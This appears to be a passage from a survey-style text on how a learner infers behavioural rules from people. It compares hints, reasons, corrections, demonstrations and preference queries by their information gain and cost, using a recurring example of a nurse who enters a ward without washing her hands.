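Roy and Huang measured how much a learner gains from hints about the rule, with a program as the teacher. The learner can ask for hints at two levels. At the first, it asks about the type of problem:

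- Does anything happen that should not?
- Is something required missing?
- Are any events in the wrong order?
- Is a task unfinished?
- Does something happen too often, or not often enough?

Each yes indicates a family of formulas. At the second level, the teacher names the events and states a requirement. For a robot that carries objects, the teacher might say that a delivery must follow every pickup, which translates to the formula "always (pickup implies eventually deliver)". Roy and Huang assume this translation is correct.

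A learner can use a hint to rank the rivals to its hypothesis, considering those most similar to the suggested family first. It can also exclude formulas that do not fit the hint, at least at first. In the results below, the hints are first-level and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival it has not excluded. The label counts again include the ten initial traces.

| Hint | Labels, unrestricted traces | Successful runs | Labels, environments | Successful runs |
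|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, used to rank | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.4 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, used to exclude | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, used to rank | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 12.6 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong, used to exclude | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 8.8 | 43 of 80 |

Correct hints saved up to two labels per target on average when the learner used them to exclude formulas. These averages include targets for which the teacher had no hint, which were half of the unrestricted targets and 2 of the 16 in environments. If the learner gained nothing on those, each hint it received saved about 3.2 labels on unrestricted traces and 2.3 in environments. Second-level hints saved 1.9 labels on unrestricted traces and 1.8 in environments, counting only the targets that had them. These counts exclude the hint questions, so a person who had to answer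 all five might not save any effort.

Ranking hardly changed the number of labels. It helped more for the learner that compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time. That learner succeeded in 64 of 80 environment runs with correct hints and in 40 without them. Wrong ranking hints did no harm when the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, because they only changed the order of the comparisons.

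The learner needed fewer labels with wrong excluding hints than with correct ones because it could stop early at a wrong formula. Needing fewer labels therefore doesn't show that a hint was correct.

Wrong second-level hints were even more harmful on unrestricted traces, although Roy and Huang had chosen each one to conflict with as few acceptable short traces as possible. So a nearly correct reason can still mislead the learner. Some of these failures may not matter in practice. In one, the learner's formula differed from the target only on a trace with no steps.

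The nurse's reason could be wrong in the same way, for example if she mentions the alarm when the urgency actually excused her. She may also invent a reason afterwards. So it is safer for the learner to use her reason to decide what to ask next, and to eliminate rules using only her verdicts.

For example, suppose she says she went in because of the alarm. The learner might expect this answer 80% of the time under the alarm exception and 10% under either the carrying exception or no rule. It might expect it 30% of the time under the strict rule, since she could mention the alarm to excuse a breach. The learner then updates the probabilities it held after the episode to about 0.31 for the strict rule, 0.62 for the alarm exception, 0.05 for the carrying exception and 0.03 for no rule.

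All four candidates remain possible, but the learner can now usefully ask whether an unwashed entry with an alarm and no equipment would comply with the washing rule. If the demonstrator says yes, the probability of the alarm exception rises to 0.96; if she says no, the probability of the strict rule rises to 0.86. Without her reason, the same answers would have raised these probabilities to only 0.75 and 0.67.

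### Choosing which reason to ask for

A more specific question may be better than an open "why". In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to ask about whatever would most change a moral judgement. For example, if somebody offered a person a cup of coffee, asking who the person was is more useful than asking when it happened, because coffee is fine for a colleague but not for a toddler.

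During training, the model generates a question and a second model generates two answers, one that supports the initial judgement and one that undermines it. The system adds each answer to the description of the situation. For each version, Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements, estimates the probabilities that the action is bad, acceptable or good. The reward for the question is larger when these probabilities differ more between the two versions.

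Pyatkin and colleagues measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In bits, it ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. If one answer gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.45. The divergence equals the information gain about the judgement if the two answers are equally likely. But the reward ignores how likely the answers are, so it can favour a question that would rarely get an informative answer.

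The researchers tested *ClarifyDelphi* on 500 situations. Raters judged each one, then said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. *ClarifyDelphi* scored 0.44 on this measure. Simple "why" questions came second with 0.37, and the same kind of model without the reward scored 0.34.

Another method generated several questions and picked the one with the largest divergence. Its questions changed Delphi's verdict for 33% of answers, compared with 25% for *ClarifyDelphi*, but the method scored only 0.35 with the human raters. A question that changes a model's judgement may therefore not change a person's. The raters also had to imagine the answers, so the study does not show how people respond when asked about their own behaviour.

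On the ward, the learner could use its candidate rules in place of Delphi and prefer questions whose likely answers would support different rules. If the nurse has already mentioned the alarm, asking what it was for might be more useful than asking "why" again, because a cardiac arrest might excuse her but a low battery would not.

Later work produces possible answers as well as questions. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to suggest contexts that make an action more or less acceptable and to explain why. Lighting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, where it could burn out of control. They started with examples from GPT-3 and trained smaller models on successive rounds of filtered output, which produced a collection of 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions. Human raters judged 85.9% of a sample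 of contexts and 98.5% of the explanations valid.

A learner could use such a model to add possible exceptions to its list before questioning the nurse. She would still have to judge them, because they would reflect general opinion rather than the customs of her ward. The explanations may be as useful as the contexts. If an alarm excuses entering without washing because a patient could die during the delay, the learner should ask whether an urgent call without an alarm does too.

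## What does asking for a correction or a fresh demonstration add?

A nurse who can't explain why she went in without washing her hands may still be able to say what she should have done. The learner can record this correction as a changed trace. If she says, "I should have washed my hands and then gone in," the new trace is {alarm, carry, wash}, {alarm, carry, enter}, which keeps the circumstances and adds a wash.

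The learner can be fairly confident that the corrected trace is acceptable, but less confident that the original was unacceptable. The nurse may mean that going in without washing broke the rule, or only that washing would have been better.

The corrected trace eliminates none of the four candidate rules, because all of them accept a visit in which somebody washes before entering. If the demonstrator meant that her original entry was unacceptable, only the strict rule remains. But she might have offered the correction only because washing is good practice. Suppose she would give it 90% of the time under the strict rule and 30% under the others. The probability of the strict rule then rises from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. To find out which she meant, the learner should also ask whether her original entry complied with the washing rule.

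A correction takes more effort than a verdict, but it can contain something the learner would not have thought to ask about. The nurse might say that she should have passed the equipment to a colleague who was already inside.

### Corrections that finish a trace

Research on automata learning includes a formal version of this request. In a correction query, the learner submits a trace, and the teacher accepts it, gives the shortest continuation that would make it acceptable, or says that none exists. Becerra-Bonache, Dediu and Tîrnăucă (2006) proposed these queries because they considered yes-or-no answers too simple for real learning, and pointed to the way adults correct children's speech.

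For example, suppose exactly one of ten possible events happens at each step, and a nurse who uses a machine must then wipe it and put it away.

| Trace | Yes-or-no answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| {use} | No | {wipe}, {store} |
| {use}, {wipe} | No | {store} |
| {use}, {wipe}, {store} | Yes | Nothing to add |

A learner that gets the correction for {use} can work out the other two rows without asking. With yes-or-no questions, it might have to try all 10 one-step continuations and up to 100 two-step ones before finding an acceptable trace. The corrections also show that the first two traces have reached different stages of the task, which the learner couldn't tell from a "no" to each.

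Becerra-Bonache, Bibire and Dediu, in *Learning DFA from Corrections*, compared correction queries with membership queries on six artificial languages. For the language of all strings made by joining copies of 0 and 110, Angluin's method needed 44 membership queries and 3 equivalence queries, while their method needed 8 correction queries and 2 equivalence queries. Across the six languages, their method needed 6 to 48 correction queries, while Angluin's needed 19 to 108 membership queries. The 2006 paper also reports a considerable average saving, but its method does no better than Angluin's in the worst case. Both methods rely on equivalence queries, which people answer badly, and on a teacher who never makes a mistake.

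This kind of correction cannot repair a violation of a prohibition. Under the strict rule, nothing the nurse does after entering unwashed will make the trace acceptable, so the teacher can only answer that no continuation exists. From that answer, the learner can still infer that every longer trace with the same beginning is also unacceptable. The learner can also rule out a weaker rule that nurses must wash at some point, because under that rule the correction would be {wash}. But the answer doesn't describe what the nurse should have done, because that would mean changing an earlier step.

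### Corrections that change earlier steps

In *Learning Balls of Strings from Edit Corrections* (Becerra-Bonache, de la Higuera and colleagues, 2008), the teacher can change any part of a sequence and returns an acceptable sequence as close as possible to the original. Closeness is measured by the number of symbols inserted, deleted or replaced. If we treat each step of a trace as one symbol, the nurse's entry needs only one edit. She could insert a step where she washes before going in, or replace the entry with a step where she stays outside.

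Several corrections can therefore be equally close. In one example from the 2008 paper, a string of four symbols has ten such corrections. The nurse will probably choose whichever seems most practical, so the learner should not conclude that she would reject the others.

With unlimited time, a learner can get the same information from yes-or-no questions as from these corrections. Tîrnăucă, in *A Note on the Relationship between Different Types of Correction Queries*, explains that the learner can find the nearest acceptable sequence by asking about every sequence one edit away, then two, and so on. In practice, a correction can save an enormous number of questions. For example, a single correction reveals the code for the door that opens for only one sequence of 20 key presses.

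Suppose the door opens for every sequence except one. The teacher corrects only unacceptable sequences, so the learner gets no correction until it happens to try the forbidden one. The 2008 paper uses a similar case to prove that learning automata from edit corrections alone can take exponentially many queries. A learner that has watched somebody break a rule has an advantage because it already has an unacceptable trace to ask about.

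### Correcting a robot by hand

Robots can also learn from people who push them. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, bring together work they began publishing in 2017 on a robot arm that carries a cup. The robot scores a path by adding up weighted features, such as the cup's height above the table and how far it tilts. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates each weight:

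new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the wanted path − feature on the planned path)

The constant α controls how fast the robot learns. After each update, the robot plans a new path with the new weights.

A push usually changes more than the person intended. Suppose somebody pushes the cup towards the table, lowering the height feature from 0.8 to 0.4, but also twists the arm, raising the tilt feature from 0.1 to 0.2. If α is 1, the weight on height falls by 0.4, as the person wanted, but the weight on tilt rises by 0.1, so the robot also learns to favour a tilted cup. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most.

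In a simulation, a person who wanted the cup lower tended to pull it towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated the weights of all features at once, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. A study with 12 people gave a more mixed result. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one at a time led to more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time kept the tilt weight closer to correct but learned the height weight less well.

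The nurse's correction could contain unintended changes too. Suppose that, to show what she should have done, she puts the equipment down, washes, and goes in empty-handed. The learner cannot tell which of these changes the rule required, so it could add the equipment back to the trace and ask whether washing and then carrying it in would comply.

Another solution is to keep the behaviour the same and change the surroundings. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, replay a robot's movement while a person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only a laptop, the laptop must be what mattered. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, but the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned this from corrections to the robot's movement, but one learned it from edits to the scene. The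 researchers made all the edits themselves, so the test does not show how easily other people could make them. On the ward, the equivalent is to ask when the same entry without washing would have been right.

### When a correction is only an improvement

A pushed path may also be better than the original without being what the person ideally wants. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, allow for this by assuming only that people prefer the corrected path to the one it replaced. They used 876 corrections, given by 120 people to a robot arm as it moved objects, to estimate where each person wanted the arm to go. Comparing the two paths at 30 matching points instead of as wholes reduced the average error from 0.70 to 0.07, on a measure where zero is a perfect match.

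Treating the nurse's correction in this way would be safe but would not identify the rule, because a preference for washing first is compatible with all four candidates.

Wang and Fitzgerald also learn from when people intervene, by assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting worse until somebody stopped it. Models that used this timing predicted when a correction would come with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for models that learned only from the corrected paths. However, people do not always intervene when a robot is failing. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), which seems to draw on the same experiment, participants could interrupt the robot whenever they liked. They made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 episodes, both early and late in the movement.

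In a longer episode, the timing of an objection could help the learner. The learner could describe the visit one step at a time and ask the nurse to interrupt as soon as something goes wrong. If she objects when somebody touches the door handle, the rule may be about touching the door, and "enter" may be the wrong fact to use.

One correction may not fix everything. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) found that a robot learned people's aims better when it considered their corrections as a connected sequence than when it learned from each one separately or only from the final path. Similarly, a nurse might say that she should have washed, then add that she should have changed her gown. Before recording the corrected trace as acceptable, the learner should therefore ask whether she would change anything else.

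### Asking for a fresh demonstration

The learner can also ask the nurse to demonstrate a new visit in circumstances the learner chooses. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) do something similar for movement in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their learner chooses where each demonstration starts and ends to help it find the boundary of a region that the demonstrator must avoid.

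The method relies on demonstrators taking short paths. If a path bends for no other reason, it must be going round the forbidden region, so the bend reveals part of the boundary. The learner repeats these steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the boundary points found so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate of the boundary and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
2. It draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each.
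3. It picks a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted path would probably press against the boundary near that point.
4. It obtains a demonstration between them and adds any new boundary points to its data.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They then checked how often each learner correctly classified points as permitted or forbidden, using 2,500 points for each unicycle test and 27,000 for the quadcopter.

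| Simulated vehicle | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first region | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second region | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third region | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the situations reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. In the unicycle tests, most of the improvement was near the boundaries, where the random method made more mistakes.

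A program, not a person, calculated each of these demonstrations by looking for a short path that obeyed the constraint. The learner assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraint and that no small change would make it shorter. A slip would break this assumption. If a person wandered off course for no reason, the learner could mistake the bend for the edge of a forbidden region. If she accidentally cut straight through a forbidden region, her path would have no bend to reveal the region.

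In the ward example, the learner might ask the nurse to act out a visit during an alarm, without equipment, in a training room where nobody could be harmed. But she may wash even if the rule doesn't require it. Suppose, as before, that nurses forget to wash on 5% of entries and wash half the time when they don't have to. If she washes, the probability of the strict rule rises only from 0.4 to about 0.49, and all four candidate rules remain possible.

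The path-based method avoids this problem because its demonstrators never do more than the constraint requires. The learner could get the same benefit by asking the nurse to enter as quickly as the washing rule allows. If she does so correctly and washes, the learner can rule out both the alarm exception and the absence of a rule. The strict rule then has a probability of about 0.67 and the carrying exception about 0.33.

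It may also help to tell the nurse what the learner is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which people taught a real robot arm after it asked for a demonstration without context, showed what it would currently do before asking, or gave an explanation based on features of the task. On the ward, the learner could explain that it knows what nurses do on ordinary visits but not what the rule requires during an alarm. If she then goes in without washing, it should check that she meant to, because she could also forget during a demonstration.

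## Which kind of question tells the learner most for its cost?

Verdicts, reasons, corrections and fresh demonstrations can all help the learner understand the case of the nurse who entered without washing. The learner cannot compare them by counting questions, because one good reason may resolve as much as three verdicts. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. A learner gains one bit from a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question if it thought both answers equally likely.

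### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain the learner is. If the candidate rules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is:

H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when the learner is certain of one rule. With four candidates, its maximum is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. After the episode, the learner gives the strict rule a probability of 0.4, the alarm exception 0.3, the carrying exception 0.2 and no rule 0.1. The entropy is therefore 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.85 bits.

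If the answers contain no errors, identifying the rule with yes-or-no questions takes, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy in bits. The three-case sequence described earlier averages 1.9 questions, which is close to this minimum.

The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

The average weights the entropy left after each possible answer by that answer's probability. Suppose the learner asks whether the observed entry complied with the washing rule. The nurse says no with probability 0.4, leaving only the strict rule and an entropy of zero. She says yes with probability 0.6, leaving three candidates and an entropy of 1.46 bits. The average entropy is 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, so the gain is 1.85 − 0.88 = 0.97 bits.

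When answers contain no errors, the gain from a verdict equals the entropy of the answer itself, so asking about the case closest to 50–50, as the table-setting robot did, yields the most information. That shortcut fails when answers are unreliable. If the nurse tossed a coin, the learner could not predict her answer at all, yet it would learn nothing. A second version of the formula allows for this:

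gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy the answer would have if the learner knew the rule

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to choose words for people to classify as positive or negative. This makes the learner less likely to ask about neutral words such as "table", where the uncertainty comes mostly from the people answering.

Suppose the nurse's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time. She then calls the observed entry compliant with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Her answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits, of which 0.47 is noise, so the gain is 0.51 bits. The errors remove almost half the information the question would otherwise give. If the errors are independent, asking the same question again adds 0.21 bits, while asking about an entry with equipment but no alarm adds 0.37.

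### What each question is worth on the ward

The table applies the same calculation to other questions. The figures for corrections and demonstrations use the assumptions from the previous section.

| Question | Assumption | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Did the observed entry comply? | No errors | 0.97 |
| Would it comply with equipment but no alarm? | No errors | 0.88 |
| Would it comply with neither? | No errors | 0.47 |
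| Why did you go in unwashed? | She gives a truthful and specific reason | 1.85 |
| Why did you go in unwashed? | Half of those who slipped would blame the alarm | 1.36 |
| What should you have done? | She says "wash first" 90% of the time under the strict rule and 30% under the others | 0.28 |
| Can you show me a visit during an alarm, without equipment? | She forgets to wash 5% of the time, and washes half the time when she need not | 0.21 |
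| Can you show me that visit, as quickly as the rule allows? | No errors | 0.97 |

A truthful and specific reason yields all 1.85 bits because each candidate would lead to a different answer: she forgot, the alarm was sounding, her hands were full, or there is no such rule. If half of those who slipped would blame the alarm, the learner hears "the alarm" with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and when it does, there is a 40% chance that she slipped. If the learner then asks for a verdict on the observed entry, and that verdict is reliable, it needs 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.9 when it asks only for verdicts.

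The learner gains much less information from a reason under less favourable assumptions. In the earlier example, the nurse might mention the alarm under any of the four rules, though with different probabilities. If the learner notes only whether she mentions it, the gain is about a quarter of a bit.

These figures also depend on which candidates the learner has listed, so they omit the value of an answer that introduces a new one, such as the nurse's remark about hand gel. They also measure uncertainty only about the rule, not about the person. Suppose the learner also wants to know whether a breach of the strict rule was a slip or deliberate, and thinks the two equally likely. Its uncertainty rises by 0.4 bits to 2.25. A verdict on the entry still yields 0.97 bits but doesn't show whether a breach was deliberate, while a truthful reason could yield all 2.25 bits.

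### Asking which of two visits is better

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, combine membership questions with preference questions about pairs of traces. Their reason is that people usually find comparisons easier and answer them more accurately.

A preference between two traces does not directly show whether either is acceptable, so the researchers assume that a person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. They call such preferences "membership-respecting". If the nurse prefers visit B to visit A, the learner can then eliminate every rule that accepts A and rejects B.

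For example, the learner might ask her to compare two entries made without washing, one empty-handed during an alarm and the other with equipment but no alarm.

| Answer | What the learner can eliminate |
|---|---|
| The entry during the alarm is better | Carrying exception |
| The entry with equipment is better | Alarm exception |
| They are equally good | Both exceptions |
| I can't compare them | Nothing |

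Comparing the two visits can't eliminate the strict rule, which forbids both, or "no such rule", which allows both. No comparison can eliminate "no such rule", because it allows everything. The learner needs at least one verdict to establish that a rule exists.

The learner therefore gains less. Suppose the nurse has to choose one of the two visits and would be equally likely to choose either one, whether the strict rule held or there were no rule. The question then yields 0.49 bits, about half as much as a reliable verdict on the observed entry.

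But preferences can make later verdicts more useful. If the nurse has ranked 15 visits from worst to best, the learner can find where they become acceptable with four verdicts. It asks about the middle visit, discards the half that her answer settles, and repeats. Ranking the visits may not be worth the effort, though, because it takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case.

### Choosing between a verdict and a comparison

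Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues let the designer set a cost a for each membership question and b for each preference question:

total cost = a × membership questions + b × preference questions

The learner cannot work out the cheapest sequence in advance, partly because it does not know how often the person will be unable to compare two traces. The researchers therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to discover from experience which ones pay best. Each round works as follows:

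1. The learner takes a few candidate rules and some traces on which they disagree. From these it picks one membership question and one preference question, each chosen to leave as few candidates as possible in the worst case.
2. It scores each question by its relative cost multiplied by the fraction of candidates that would remain. A lower score is better.
3. Two advisory rules turn such scores into probabilities for asking each question. One looks at the worst case, ignoring the possibility that the person cannot compare the traces. The other looks at how well each type of question has done so far.
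4. The learner picks an advisory rule, favouring the one that has given better advice, and draws a question using its probabilities.

The score in the second step can rank a useless question above a useful one. Suppose a verdict costs 4 and a comparison costs 1. A verdict that halves the list scores 4/4 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a comparison that eliminates nothing gets a better (lower) score of 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Dividing information gain by cost would avoid this, because a useless question would then score zero. Even with the current score, the learner makes progress because it chooses questions partly at random and so keeps asking for some verdicts.

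In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to learn that after entering water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A program answered the learner's questions and could not compare about one pair in ten. As the researchers raised the cost of a membership question, the learner asked fewer of them and made an average of 2.03 more comparison requests for each one it avoided. Replacing membership questions with comparisons therefore saves the person effort if answering a membership question takes more than about twice as much effort as making a comparison.

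The second experiment concerned a car learning how close to other vehicles its user was happy to drive and how long the user would wait to arrive. According to the text, avoiding one membership question added 2.4 "membership queries", apparently a slip for preference queries, since the same passage describes a rise in comparisons.

The ratio of two comparisons per verdict does not hold in general. The researchers also tested seven small artificial languages often used as benchmarks for learning automata. The table shows three of them, with a verdict costing eight times as much as a comparison. The total costs are calculated from the reported averages and exclude equivalence questions, which were equally frequent with and without comparisons.

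| Language | Verdicts if the learner never compares | Verdicts if it can compare | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| Fourth | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| Seventh | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

Comparisons reduced the total cost for five of the seven languages, though they made little difference for the first. For the fifth language, the learner needed 1.3 comparisons to avoid each verdict, and the total cost fell by half. For the seventh it needed 12, so it would have done better to ask only for verdicts.

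### Detecting contradictory answers

Comparisons also let the learner notice mistakes. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues look for two kinds of contradiction. The nurse's preferences can form a loop, where she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences can also conflict with her verdicts. For example, she might say that the entry during an alarm was better than the one with equipment, but then reject the alarm entry and accept the equipment entry.

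The learner can find both kinds of conflict by drawing an arrow from each less preferred trace to the one preferred over it. A loop of arrows means the preferences are circular, and an arrow from an accepted trace to a rejected one means the person preferred the trace she rejected. When the rules are automata, the researchers instead give all the answers to a program that searches for an automaton consistent with them. If none exists, the program identifies a set of conflicting answers, which the learner can drop or ask the person to correct.

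A learner that finds a conflict can't tell from it which answer was wrong, so dropping the whole set may discard correct answers too. In the researchers' test, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose. If the nurse's answers fit none of the candidates, the list may be incomplete rather than an answer wrong, as with the exception that needed both circumstances. If the nurse is consistently wrong about the rule, the answers won't conflict.

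### Dividing the gain by the cost

A more informative question can still be a poor choice if it takes too much effort, so the usual method is to divide each question's expected gain by the effort it takes. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this ratio to choose questions that supplement uncertain visual evidence. Once one explanation is probable enough, its system switches to looking for questions that would best distinguish that explanation from the others.

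Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, concludes that a learner choosing between two types of question should ask the costlier one only if the ratio of the gains exceeds the ratio of the costs. On the ward, a reason that yields 1.36 bits tells the learner more for its cost than a reliable verdict does if it costs less than 1.4 times as much. If the nurse's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, that limit rises to about 2.7 times.

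*QUIVER* helps a user choose among designs that trade off several goals. The system can evaluate another design, ask which of two outcomes the user prefers, or ask an adjustment question, which is how much one outcome would have to change to be as good as the other. Burnat tested the system when adjustment questions take more effort to answer each time it asks one, as they might for a tired user. At the highest rate of fatigue, the system asked the user 70 questions instead of 159, and the share that were adjustment questions fell from 62% to 55%.

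On the hardest problem, the system's final recommendation fell short of the best possible one by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for the alternatives. This is weak evidence that choosing between question types helps, because the 2.82 average comes from only five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and all the users were simulated.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) compares four kinds of request: demonstrations, corrections, preferences and yes-or-no verdicts. The robot keeps a sample of the preferences a person might have and estimates how someone with each set of preferences would respond to a question. It uses these estimates to find the question of each kind with the highest expected gain, then compares those four questions.

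When all four kinds of question had the same cost, the robot usually began by asking for a demonstration and then switched to preferences. In a task of estimating eight numbers, where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to preferences. This order makes sense because an answer that can take many forms is useful when the robot knows little, and once few possibilities remain, the robot can choose a comparison that distinguishes between them.

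The researchers then set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a verdict, and the robot asked for more verdicts. However, they divide the gain by the logarithm of the cost, which favours high-cost questions more than dividing by the cost itself would. If a demonstration yields 1.5 bits and a verdict 0.6, the verdict scores higher when the gain is divided by the cost (0.12 against 0.075), but the demonstration scores higher when it is divided by the cost's natural logarithm (0.50 against 0.37). The result also depends on the unit of cost. If a designer wrote the same costs as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula would divide by zero for a verdict.

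Across the simulated tasks, the robot learned better on average than robots that used only one kind of request or always asked for three demonstrations before turning to preferences. Its advantage was clearest when it had to ask every question from the same starting point, because a second demonstration from there would look much like the first. The simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that the effect of human errors may depend on the type of answer, because a flawed demonstration can still be good enough, while a wrong verdict means the opposite of what the person intended.

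The best kind of question also depends on how the learner represents what it is trying to learn. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) compared learners that estimated only how much each feature of a task mattered with learners that also estimated which value of each feature the person wanted. In simulations, the two kinds of learner chose different mixtures of questions, and a learner usually did best when its representation matched the teacher's. Similarly, a learner on the ward whose list contains no exceptions would have little reason to ask about alarms.

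### Deciding whether to ask at all

Sometimes the best choice is to ask nothing yet. *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning* (Bullard, 2019) describes a robot that learns to recognise objects for packing or preparing lunch. It can request an example of a type of object, ask what a particular object is, or ask which features matter. For each possible question, it predicts how well it could distinguish the objects afterwards and how balanced its collection of examples would be, and it asks only if it expects an improvement.

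In the packing task, accuracy leveled off after about 20 questions with Bullard's strategies for combining question types, and after about 40 with strategies that used one type. Much of the benefit came from asking which features mattered. When a robot chose question types at random, its accuracy rose sharply once it asked about features.

Waiting helped in the other task, where objects changed as someone prepared the food. When the scene changed only every 20 time steps, robots using the other strategies asked all 60 questions in 60 steps and saw few of the changes. The robot that could wait spread its questions over 374 steps and became significantly more accurate. One of the researchers answered all the questions, so the experiment does not show how well the strategies work with other people.

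On the ward, a learner that asks only about visits it has just observed might likewise save its questions until an alarm goes off. If it can also ask about hypothetical visits, it has less reason to wait.

### Richer questions and richer answers

A yes-or-no answer yields at most one bit, and a badly chosen question may yield far less. In the earlier example of the door that opens for only one sequence of 20 key presses, asking whether a particular sequence opens it yields about 0.00002 bits if all sequences are equally likely. The learner can do better by asking about many sequences at once. The question "Does every sequence that starts with 0 fail?" yields a full bit, and 20 such questions reveal the code.

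*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies this type of question, which it calls a region query. The learner chooses a set of cases and asks whether they all have a given label. On the ward, the learner might ask, "Is every unwashed entry during an alarm acceptable?"

They illustrate it with points on a plane that a hidden straight line divides into positive and negative. The learner draws two lines that split the points into four regions, each with about a quarter of the points. The hidden line can pass through at most three regions, so at least one lies entirely on one side of it. The learner can find such a region and label its points in at most eight questions, by asking about each region twice, once for each label. Repeating this on the remaining points would label a million of them in roughly 400 questions. If the learner asked only about single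 points, it might have to ask about every one.

The general result depends on how varied the possible rules are, which Kontonis and colleagues measure by the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. They prove that a learner can always label n cases with a number of region queries proportional to d × log n, using regions whose own VC dimension is at most 6d. But they construct sets of rules for which a learner limited to simpler regions needs a number of questions that grows as a power of n. So a learner may have to choose between asking many simple questions and asking fewer that are harder to describe.

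The proof assumes correct answers. A nurse asked whether every unwashed entry during an alarm is acceptable would have to think of counterexamples, and might say yes after considering only the typical case. People tend to approve incorrect specifications, which suggests that this is a real danger.

The learner can also ask questions with more than two possible answers. A person who chooses one of four words and labels it as positive or negative can give eight different answers, so each answer conveys up to 3 bits. A person who ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end can give 120 different answers, so each conveys up to 6.9 bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average number of questions, and this limit is inversely proportional to the maximum number of bits per answer.

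In simulations based on people's ratings of words, their learner reached 75% accuracy after about 1,310 labels, 468 choices from four words, or 191 rankings of four words. Choices therefore reduced the number of questions by a factor of 2.8 and rankings by a factor of 6.9, close to the theoretical ratios. But people took longer to rank words than to label one. At the measured response times, choices would take the least time, about 51 minutes, compared with 55 for rankings and 95 for labels.

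### When the most informative question is not the most useful

Information gain weights all distinctions between rules equally, but some may not affect what the learner does. Suppose the learner is a delivery robot that carries equipment into the room on routine visits and never responds to alarms. An unnecessary wash takes 1 unit of time, and an unwashed entry that breaks the rule does harm equivalent to 20 units. There is a 30% chance that the rule allows unwashed entry with equipment alone, so the robot should wash, which wastes an expected 0.3 units per visit.

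Asking whether the nurse's own entry complied yields the most information, 0.97 bits, but the answer would not change what the robot does. It should wash if she says no, and also if she says yes, because the chance that equipment alone is an excuse would then be 50%, too low to justify the risk of not washing. Asking about an entry with equipment and no alarm yields only 0.88 bits, but a reliable answer would settle whether the robot should wash and save the 0.3 units. Over 100 visits the answer is worth 30 units, so the robot should ask if the burden on the nurse is smaller than that.

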